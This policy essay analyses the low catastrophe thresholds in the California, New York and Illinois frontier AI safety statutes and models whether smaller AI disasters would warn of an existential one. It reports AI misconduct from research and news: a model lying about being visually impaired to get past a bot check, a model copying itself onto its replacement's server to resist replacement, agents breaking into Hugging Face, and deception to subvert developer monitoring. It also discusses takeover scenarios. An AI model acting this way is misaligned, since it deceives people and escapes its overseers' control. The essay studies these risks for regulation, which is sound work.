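# Low statutory thresholds as a way to regulate precursors of existential AI catastrophe

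## What the statutes count as a catastrophe, and what a precursor is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a handful of companies have the money and computers to train them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require those companies to plan for catastrophes their models might help cause and to report certain dangerous events to the state. All three laws count a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage.

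Many researchers who worry about advanced AI are concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is far worse than a disaster with 51 casualties. Defenders of the low casualty figure argue that smaller AI disasters may share their causes with an existential one and may come earlier, while people can still learn from them, so a law that covers the smaller ones helps build oversight in time. Critics reply that the low figure encourages regulators to expand their mission and weakens the meaning of "catastrophe". The usual one-line summary of the statutes omits details that matter to both arguments, in some cases more than the casualty figure does.

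### California's definition, element by element

The first of these statutes was California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

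The central term is "catastrophic risk", and its definition begins with a "foreseeable and material" risk. A developer therefore has to consider harms that have not happened, but not every imaginable harm. The statute gives no probability for either word, so the developer has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mass poisoning is "material", and a court might later review that decision.

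The definition also requires a causal link. The risk must be that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only or main cause. Because storage and use count, the definition also covers models that a company keeps on its own servers and has never released.

An incident meets the statute's harm threshold if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if the property it damages or destroys, tangible or intangible, adds up to losses of over $1 billion. An incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would qualify. Falls in the value of shares do not count, so a stock market crash alone could not meet the test. The threshold is commonly shortened to "fifty deaths", including in the synopsis of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an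 analysis for legislators that gives the full wording a page later.

All of this harm must arise from a single incident. If a model helped defraud a hundred thousand people in unconnected episodes, the total losses could be well over $1 billion and still not meet this requirement, because each episode would fall far short of that amount. The statute does not define "incident", so there is some room to argue about where one ends and the next begins.

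Finally, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- helping someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

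The legislature also excluded risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere (other than from another such model). It excluded risks from lawful federal government activity too, and risks from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

SB 53's definition sets a minimum size of harm but no maximum, so it covers some routes to human extinction, although the law never uses the word "extinction". A pandemic that a model helped someone engineer would meet the definition whether it killed 51 people or eight billion. The harm must also meet conditions other than size. If a criminal gang closely steered a model through an attack on a power grid, the attack would seem to fall outside the cyberattack clause, whatever the death toll, because humans were supervising the model. A slow loss of human influence over the economy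 or the state, which some researchers regard as a route to existential catastrophe, falls outside the definition because it involves no single incident. Lowering the threshold to five people would bring neither case under the law.

### A risk to plan for, an event to report

SB 53 uses the definition mainly to set what companies must plan for. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties, which apply even if nobody has been hurt. It must publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects the model's weights (the trained numbers that make the model work). When it releases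 a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

Reporting works differently. It starts from an event, which the statute calls a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
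2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties apply to every frontier developer, but the statute's civil penalties (up to $1 million per violation) apply only to large ones.

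The harm that triggers a report varies across the list. For stolen weights and loss of control, one death or bodily injury is enough, even if the injury is not serious. Deception of the developer requires no harm. Only the category for a materialized catastrophic risk directly uses the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, reads this category as requiring harm on that full scale. That is the natural reading, but SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally, and a lawyer might argue that an attack that killed twenty people and could have killed thousands also qualifies.

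The severity threshold is the amount of death, injury or damage at which the law counts a harm as catastrophic. It is separate from the reporting trigger, which is the condition that obliges a developer to tell the government about an event. If California raised its severity threshold to 10,000 deaths, developers would have fewer risks to plan for, but they would still have to report a loss of control that injured one person. If California lowered the threshold to five, developers still would not have to report a theft of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone.

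Catastrophes and precursors come closest to overlapping in the deception clause. The clause requires no harm, but someone has to judge that the model's behavior made an above-threshold disaster materially more likely, which is hard to show when little went wrong. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the state's position was that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

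The requirement of actual harm was a late change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed a narrowing of certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm" among the amendments made to meet opponents' concerns. The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers still has a somewhat broader definition, under which the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident even if it leads only to loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not expand what a company must report.

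### The same figures in three states

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and as the inspiration for similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315, repeat California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. Both will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's (2026) online copy of the state code and, for Illinois, the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

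| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 people | More than 50 people | More than 50 people |
| Property damage or loss | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Critical safety incidents | Four kinds | Same four kinds | Same four kinds |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
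| Deadline if death or serious physical injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The California, New York and Illinois statutes define a catastrophe in effectively the same way, but they differ in timing and enforcement. New York and Illinois give developers days, while California gives them two weeks, and both New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

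### How far the figure lies below a global catastrophe

Researchers who study the largest risks use "catastrophe" for much larger events than the statutes do. In the introduction to their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković did not set an exact threshold, but they wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not count as a global catastrophe, while one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would. The Global Priorities Project, a British research group, set a higher threshold in 2016, counting only events that kill roughly a tenth of the world's population or do comparable harm.

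Ten million deaths is 200,000 times the statutory threshold of 50 people, or a little over five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A tenth of a world population of about 8.2 billion is 820 million people, which is just over seven orders of magnitude above the threshold, and extinction is just over eight. The gap in money is smaller, at four orders of magnitude from $1 billion to $10 trillion. Even the disaster that Bostrom and Ćirković gave as an example of one too small to count would have 200 times as many victims as the statutes require. These comparisons understate the gap in severity, because they treat the threshold as 50 deaths when 51 serious injuries would meet it.

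A body count also misses part of what "existential" means. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction, but also a permanent global tyranny, which could in principle arise with few deaths. These outcomes differ from other disasters because nobody can recover from them. After an accident that kills 51 people, or even millions, survivors can hold an inquiry and change the rules.

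### Precursors, warning shots and near misses

The case for a low threshold depends on a link between smaller disasters and existential catastrophe, and people describe that link in three distinct ways.

A precursor is an event or condition that shares a cause with a much worse outcome and could have led to it. In the SARS outbreak of 2003, for example, a coronavirus new to humans spread from person to person across several countries and killed nearly 800 people before health authorities contained it. Seventeen years later, another new coronavirus, which spread more easily from people who did not yet feel ill, killed millions.

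A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of existential catastrophe, that could move people to act against the larger risk. In March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The next month, Japan's parliament banned the manufacture and possession of sarin. The attack caused far fewer than 50 deaths but may well pass 50 when serious injuries are included, which is one reason the "fifty deaths" shorthand for the threshold is misleading.

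A near miss is a precursor that caused little or no harm. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and told his superiors it was one. Nobody was hurt, and the public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s.

"Precursor" refers to an event's causes, while "warning shot" refers to how people react to it, so an event can be one without being the other. Petrov's false alarm was a precursor of nuclear war, but it could warn almost no one because so few people knew about it. An event can also frighten the public into action without sharing any important cause with the disaster they fear.

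The statutes' planning duties cover a precursor if the developer could have foreseen it, it would pass the severity threshold, and it involves one of the three listed kinds of conduct. Developers must also report much smaller precursors if a loss of control or a theft of weights injured someone. Only the deception clause covers a near miss that injured nobody.

Three claims about the low threshold remain to be tested. Its defenders say it catches precursors, which requires that smaller AI disasters tend to come before the largest one and that the statutes cover them. Some critics say it invites mission creep, the gradual extension of a law or agency beyond its original purpose. Others argue that calling 51 injuries a catastrophe will weaken the word when someone needs it to describe the deaths of millions.

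## The argument for setting the figure low

California could have drawn the line for a catastrophe at a million deaths, or written its law around extinction itself. The strategic case for a figure as low as 50 rests on five premises:

1. Extinction allows no learning afterwards.
2. Law works through events and risks that people can observe, assess and litigate.
3. Some smaller disasters share causes with the largest ones.
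4. Reporting channels, trained staff and legal precedent take years to build.
5. A law framed around extinction would win fewer votes and be harder to apply.

If all five claims hold, legislators who fear extinction should write a law about much smaller disasters, and do it early. The list is a reconstruction. California's lawmakers argued for parts of it, but in the bill analyses, findings and hearing discussed below, nobody used it to explain the figure of 50.

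### Acting before the evidence is complete

Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity cannot handle existential risks by trial and error. For extinction, this is true by definition. The lessons could come from smaller disasters instead, but his argument does not show that they must. Laboratory tests and the history of other industries could also provide lessons, without new victims.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early, on thin evidence, may produce measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if AI capabilities jump suddenly.

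Governor Newsom had faced both halves of this dilemma a few months earlier. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", but he objected to the bill partly because he thought it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading.

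Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), proposed easing the dilemma with "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information about a risk while its size is still in dispute. Examples include public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and adverse event reporting, which collects accounts of harm after a product is in use. Such rules require the people who would know first to disclose what they know, without the government having to decide now whether a model will cause a disaster.

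Bommasani and colleagues also argued that evidence should include more than harms that have already occurred. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. This weakens the argument that the figure should be low because extinction allows no learning. If tests and models can supply good evidence, a law could target the largest risks directly and require test results about them. Smaller disasters matter most as evidence where tests are unreliable, and tests of AI may well be unreliable. Bommasani and colleagues noted that models can often detect that they are being evaluated, so a test, unlike a real accident, may understate what a model would do in ordinary use.

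The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, restated the dilemma but dropped the possibility that early measures might prove unnecessary. It described the risk of acting too soon as "entrenching ineffective policies". It also reported that risks that had been hypothetical were now documented: models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

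### What a company or a court can work with

If a law covered only extinction, no one could file an incident report or impose a fine after the event. The law could still make companies plan, just as building codes make builders plan for collapses that have not happened. But a developer would have to decide whether extinction was a "foreseeable and material" risk of its next model, and experts disagree widely. On AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, Bommasani and colleagues found that some experts thought serious harm was decades away while others thought it could come within months, so a company could cite a respected expert for either answer.

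Questions about a disaster with 51 casualties are easier to answer than questions about an existential catastrophe. One can ask, for example, whether a model could shut down a hospital network without supervision or help a novice produce a known pathogen. Developers already run tests of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

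A number also gives more guidance than a phrase. The version of SB 1047 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed in June used the term "mass casualties" without a number, so a developer could only guess whether twenty deaths would count. "More than 50" removes the guesswork, but "more than 5,000" would too, so the need for clarity is a reason to set a figure but not to set it low.

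The premise that small and large disasters share causes does more to justify a low figure, but it is stronger for some disasters than for others. It fits engineered disease well, because a model may give much the same help to someone building a pathogen whether the outbreak kills 51 people or spreads around the world. The death toll depends largely on how the pathogen spreads and how fast health authorities respond. The premise also fits loss of control fairly well, since a model that can escape supervision to do limited damage has already overcome one of the main obstacles to doing more. A billion-dollar theft by an unsupervised agent is a weaker case, because it may result from little more than poor security at a bank.

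A casualty count is a poor guide to causes, however, and some of the most informative precursors have no casualties, so even a threshold of one injury would miss them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed several from research settings in its analyses of SB 53. In one, GPT-4 tried to hire a human to get past a test that blocks bots, and claimed to be a person with impaired vision. In another, a model due for replacement copied its own code onto the computer meant for its successor. Bommasani and colleagues judged that this general type of deceptive behavior was harmless so far but might foreshadow later harm.

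A small disaster could also share every cause with extinction but happen too late to help prevent it. Assessing that possibility requires models and forecasts of the order of events.

### Years to build, and votes to win

SB 53's history gives good support to the claim that institutions take years to build. The July 2025 draft would have required yearly independent audits, but only from 2030. The Assembly committee explained that the young AI auditing industry needed time to grow. Legislators had therefore judged that one part of the system needed more than four years, though they removed the audits altogether by September. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that the Assembly committee quoted in 2024, had argued more generally that AI moves faster than policymaking, and that regulation that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late.

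An institution also needs practice in order to learn. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives regular summaries of large developers' internal risk assessments, so its staff will get practice at reading them. They will get far less practice with incidents if few events qualify, and courts will set no precedent unless the attorney general brings a case. Staff may also learn less from incident reports than they could. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep.

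A bad choice in an early rule can also last. Bommasani and colleagues warned that early design decisions tend to persist, and recommended ways to revise thresholds over time, including replacing the measure itself. SB 53 follows this advice only in part. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it has no duty to reconsider the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

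The premise about votes has the weakest support. No bill in this history with extinction as its legal test has been put to a vote. SB 1047, which California's Senate passed 32 to 1, measured harm in mass casualties and dollars. An Assembly committee analysis of the bill opened with a warning about human extinction and praised the bill as a strong framework for oversight in the face of that risk. Open talk of extinction did not obviously frighten legislators away, but the Senate had already voted when the analysis appeared.

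The main objections did not concern the framing either. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused only on the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that other critics disliked the bill's new liability, its shutdown requirement and its rules for cloud computing companies. Lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). As far as these accounts go, companies fought over what the law would make them do.

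One piece of evidence on the other side comes from a hearing in September 2025, when the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener for his worst scenario and mentioned the destruction of the human race. He listed weapons of mass destruction, the banking system, the electric grid and large-scale cybercrime, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Perhaps he thought the risk of a blackout would persuade more colleagues than the risk of extinction, but he did not say so. The bill passed the committee 12 to 1.

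### Where the number 50 came from

California's drafts changed in two directions at once, as the committee's summaries of them show.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties", no number | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
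| Harm added up over | One incident, or several related ones for cyberattacks | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Theft of model weights | Report if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm | Report | Report if death or injury results |
| Deception of the developer | No separate category | Report | Report if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Between July and September 2025, legislators halved the number of victims required by the definition. Over the same weeks, they also reduced the reporting duties and stopped counting a series of related incidents as one catastrophe. Reducing those duties would be odd if they had lowered the figure to learn about warning shots.

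In July, when the figure was still 100, the Assembly committee called it a "high threshold" that would capture only the most dire situations, which is nearly the opposite of the warning-shot reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) dropped the remark from its September analysis and listed thirteen ways amendments had narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents. The list does not include the change from 100 to 50, which the committee did not explain. The smaller number may have been traded for the stricter "single incident" rule, but that is a guess.

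Lawmakers said they wanted early warning, in two passages that don't mention the figure. In the opening findings of SB 53 (AGORA's copy), the Legislature declared a need to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks, and called timely incident reports essential for keeping authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". The Assembly committee wrote that the reporting system should identify potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes".

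At the September hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, Wiener said the bill would help California get ahead of the risks. He added that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the strong reaction could crush innovation. He feared that a warning shot would provoke too much regulation, whereas the strategic case rests on the concern that the lessons will come too late. No legislator or witness at the hearing explained the number 50. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, which opposed the bill, did not mention it either, at least in the part of their joint letter that the Assembly committee reprinted. There they attacked the revenue test, the penalties and the whistleblower rules.

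Commentators have gone somewhat further. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes the framework and reporting rules as a way to produce information for better laws later. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a choice to regulate in advance instead of after the fact. Both are inferences about the law's general design, and neither concerns the figure. So the idea that California chose a low number to catch warning shots is an interpretation of the statute, not a reason the lawmakers in these documents gave.

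### Planning for a disaster and hearing about one

An argument can be sound even if no legislator made it. But "set the threshold low" can mean two things. A low figure in a planning duty widens the range of risks that a company must assess before anyone is hurt. A low figure in a reporting trigger brings more events to the government's attention after they happen. The two versions lean on the premises differently:

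| Premise | Low figure in a planning duty | Low figure in a reporting trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction allows no learning | Needed | Needed |
| Law needs something to work on | Risks that a company can assess in advance | Events that someone can observe |
| Smaller disasters share causes with the largest | Needed, so that safeguards against one also reduce the other | Needed, and the smaller event must also come first and reveal its cause |
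| Institutions take years to build | Helpful, as companies need time to develop tests | Needed, as the channel must exist before the event |
| Extinction would win fewer votes | Needed only to explain why the law does not name extinction | Needed only for the same reason |

The planning version of the argument depends on fewer assumptions. It would hold even if no small disaster ever happened, provided that the precautions a company takes against a 51-casualty accident also make a far larger one less likely. The reporting version holds only if a smaller incident comes before the catastrophe and officials understand the reports they receive and act on them.

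The planning version of the argument fits SB 53's figure of 50 better than the version about learning from warning shots, because most of the statute's reporting triggers use other tests, such as a single injury. Singer helped design the evidence-generating approach as a lead writer of *The California Report*. He and Phillips-Robins called the reporting triggers "a high bar for what needs to be reported". They accepted that the high bar would spare companies some work, but thought that it might also hamper governments in dealing with future harms.

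The low figure adds more planning for some risks than for others. If California had set the threshold at 10,000 victims instead of 50, a developer would still have to study whether its model could help someone build a contagious pathogen, and would probably run the same tests. But it could stop planning for an unsupervised cyberattack that might kill 200 hospital patients. The lower threshold therefore mainly adds coverage of cyberattacks and other crimes by autonomous systems, which are less closely linked to extinction than disease is.

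Covering more risks can divide a company's limited attention. Suppose a company sees a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident killing 51 people and a 0.01 percent yearly chance of one killing everyone. The expected toll is about half a death a year for the smaller accident and about 820,000 for extinction. SB 53 classes both as catastrophic risks. It allows companies to set several tiers of capability thresholds but does not require them to. The Legislature declared, in the findings that AGORA reproduces, that safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to the scale of the risk. A company that spent most of its effort on the likelier, smaller accident would be acting against the spirit of that declaration, but probably would not breach any duty in the statute.

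### Naming loss of control instead

A legislator concerned mainly with extinction could instead name loss of control in the law without setting a minimum number of deaths. A model that copies itself to a server beyond its developer's reach has injured nobody, but this is closer to the feared outcome than most billion-dollar thefts are. SB 53 mentions loss of control, but only in connection with harm.

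Earlier drafts came closer to this alternative. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a model acting autonomously without a user's request, an escape of its weights, or a critical failure of the controls on it, even if no one was hurt. But the event had to "demonstrably" raise the risk of a critical harm, which the bill defined by mass casualties or $500 million in damage, so reporting still depended indirectly on a severity threshold. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 went further and would have required a report whenever a model used deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring outside a test, whether or not this injured anyone or was expected to.

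Control is hard to define, and SB 53 does not define it. It is unclear, for example, whether a coding agent that keeps running for a minute after being told to stop is out of control. A broad definition could send a small state office too many trivial reports to handle, while a narrow one would let companies' lawyers decide what to report to the state. Naming loss of control would also miss some routes to extinction, such as terrorists using an obedient model to build a pathogen.

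Some measure of harm is hard to avoid in planning, since the people assessing a model need to know how bad an outcome they are looking for. The case for dropping the casualty threshold is much stronger for reporting, because a rule that covers only incidents with injuries misses the evidence from incidents that hurt no one. Wiener seems to have moved some way in that direction. Pho reports that after SB 53 failed to cover the OpenAI breach of July 2026, Wiener called the omission a mistake.

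## Models and forecasts of whether smaller disasters come first and prompt action

A low threshold can help officials learn from early accidents only if a smaller AI disaster happens before an existential one and people act on it in time. The record of deadly AI disasters is too short to check either condition, so people have to rely on statistics from other disasters, simple probability models, surveys of forecasters, and an ongoing debate among AI safety advocates about whether anyone would heed a warning.

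### How many small disasters for each large one

The death tolls of wars, terrorist attacks and some industrial accidents roughly follow a power law, meaning that the chance that an event kills at least x people is proportional to x^(-a), where a is called the tail exponent. Events with at least 1,000 deaths are a tenth as common as events with at least 100 if a is 1, and about a third as common if a is 0.5. A small exponent means that very large events are relatively frequent, which statisticians call a heavy tail.

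For each event that kills a million people or more, a power law predicts (1,000,000/50)^a events that kill 50 or more.

| Tail exponent a | Events with 50+ deaths for each with 1,000,000+ | Chance that the first event with 50+ deaths kills fewer than a million | Increase in events covered if the threshold is 50 instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 99.995% | 20 times |
| 0.5 | about 141 | 99.3% | 4.5 times |
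| 0.25 | about 12 | 92% | 2.1 times |

The percentages assume that events are independent and arrive in random order. On that assumption, a smaller disaster almost always comes first, even when the tail is very heavy. The last column gives less support for a low threshold, because lowering it from 1,000 deaths to 50 only about doubles the number of events covered when giant disasters are relatively common, which is when warnings matter most.

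Researchers usually publish an exponent that is one larger than a, so the figures below are converted. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 10,878 attacks since 1968 that killed or injured at least one person. They found a tail exponent of about 1.4 for deaths and about 1.5 for deaths and injuries combined. The combined pattern held from 47 casualties upward, which is close to the statutory threshold, though they also counted minor injuries. Extending the line for deaths gives more than 800,000 attacks that kill at least 50 people for each attack that kills at least a million. But the deadliest attack in their data killed 2,749 people, so this estimate extrapolates to a death toll more than 300 times the largest they observed.

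The exponent also depends heavily on which attacks one counts. *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism* reports figures equivalent to a = 0.71 for terrorism in the rich G7 countries and a = 1.5 elsewhere. These exponents imply about 1,100 smaller attacks for each million-death attack in the G7 and about 2.8 million elsewhere, a 2,500-fold difference within terrorism alone.

Wars have a much heavier tail. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analyzed 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and found an exponent equivalent to a = 0.53. That is close to the middle row of the table, but the pattern holds only for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, about 140 times the statutory threshold. Clauset suggested that different processes may generate smaller wars. Among wars above that minimum, there are only about 14 for each one with a million battle deaths or more.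 *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives a median of 7,900 battle deaths for an interstate war and 16.6 million for the Second World War.

*Escalation dynamics* also lists three ways a war can become large: starting large, lasting a long time, or growing more intense. An AI disaster that escalated would be small only for its first hours or days. This early stage would be part of the same event as the catastrophe, so a count of separate small events would not show whether anyone had time to step in.

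Nuclear accidents suggest another reason small events can be a poor guide to large ones. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured damage in dollars and found a tail exponent of about 0.55 for the period after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounted for nearly 60 percent of the damage from the 174 accidents in their database. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", meaning outliers too big for the pattern that fits the rest. Once a release of radiation passes a certain size, it seems to grow uncontrollably. If AI accidents did the same past some level of capability, estimates based on small accidents would understate the likelihood of the largest.

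A heavy tail also makes it hard to tell whether precautions are working. Clauset calculated that the relatively low number of large wars since 1945 would have to continue for about another century after 2003 before statisticians could distinguish a trend toward peace from luck. Regulators would similarly learn very little about the chance of an enormous AI disaster from a decade without a serious one.

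None of these exponents comes from data on AI, and a power law describes only how often events of each size occur. If a faulty AI system caused a train crash that killed 60 people, the crash would count as a small disaster but not as a precursor of an AI takeover, because the two would share no important cause.

### A takeover with no smaller versions

Some researchers argue that the worst AI disaster would differ from smaller ones in kind, not just in scale. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would wait until it could succeed in killing everyone rather than make clumsy attempts that people could stop. Any earlier disaster would therefore come from a much weaker AI, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make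 a bioweapon, for example, companies might respond that the problem was the wrong people having AI, and that they needed to build a better one quickly to defend against pandemics.

Others think that partial failures are fairly likely. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model that wanted to keep its goals, and expected retraining to change them, might act before it was ready. Models are also very good at some things and weak at others, so a model could overestimate its chances, act, and fail in public.

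Someone can put both possibilities into one small model. Suppose precursors occur at random at an average rate of p per year, and a sudden takeover with no smaller version occurs at a rate of j per year. The chance that a precursor comes first is p/(p+j). Society then needs L years to respond, and the chance that no takeover happens during those years is e^(-jL). Multiplying the two gives the chance of a usable warning:

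p/(p+j) × e^(-jL)

With p = 0.2 (a precursor every five years on average), j = 0.05 and L = 2, the chance of a usable warning is 0.8 × 0.905, or about 72 percent. If the tail exponent is 0.5, raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 1,000 makes qualifying precursors 4.5 times rarer. This lowers p to about 0.045 and the chance of a usable warning to about 43 percent.

All of these inputs are illustrative. The value of j matters most, and it is the one people know least about:

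| Yearly rate of a sudden takeover (j) | Chance of one within ten years, if nothing changes | Usable warning, threshold 50 | Usable warning, threshold 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 93% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 39% | 72% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 55% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 34% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 11% | 3% |

In this model, the lower threshold helps most when the danger of a takeover is serious but not overwhelming. It raises the chance of a timely warning by about 30 percentage points when j is 0.05 or 0.1. The gain is smaller when j is 0.01, because a warning would probably come in time even with the higher threshold, and when j is 0.5, because a warning probably wouldn't come in time even with the lower one.

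With the original inputs, a five-year delay in responding also cuts the chance of a usable warning from 72 to 62 percent, and a ten-year delay cuts it to 49 percent. Congress and state legislatures can take that long to act on far simpler subjects.

Changing the number in a statute does not change how often disasters happen. An AI accident that killed 60 people would be on the news whatever the law called it, and legislators could react to it. The drop from 72 to 43 percent therefore helps defend a legal threshold only if the response depends on the legal definition, so that a disaster below the threshold leads to no report, inquiry or new precautions. That is only partly true in California, because most of SB 53's reporting triggers use other tests.

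Constant rates are also unrealistic. If AI improves gradually, weak systems will have years to fail before any system can take over. j then starts near zero, and the formula understates the chance of an early warning. But j may be climbing quickly by the time the warning arrives, which would leave less time to act on it. The deadline for a useful warning may also come well before anyone dies. Once people can no longer reverse an AI's control of important systems, a warning is useless, even if life still seems normal.

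### What forecasters expect

Surveys of forecasters give some idea of more realistic rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among AI experts, 70 percent among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and 35 percent among the general public. If such an event occurs, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2031.

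Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 31 percent chance by 2035, or roughly 4 percent a year, which is a fifth of the illustrative rate of 20 percent a year. The survey's event requires about as many deaths as the statutory one, but it leaves out injuries and requires a hundred times as much damage.

Experts in the same survey also estimated the chance of a much larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Their median estimates were 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and 0.08, 1 and 2 percent if it progresses slowly. With rapid progress, the 2050 estimate averages about 0.2 percent a year over the next quarter century. If every such catastrophe were sudden, p = 0.04, j = 0.002 and a two-year lag would give a 95 percent chance of a usable warning.

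Some people closer to the technology are much more worried. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies how to make models behave as intended, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Ten percent over ten years is a rate of about 0.0105 a year. With the survey's rate for smaller disasters, the chance of a usable warning is then 78 percent. With j = 0.05 instead, it is 40 percent. The order of events therefore looks fairly favorable on most of the published forecasts, except to someone who thinks a sudden takeover is quite likely within ten years.

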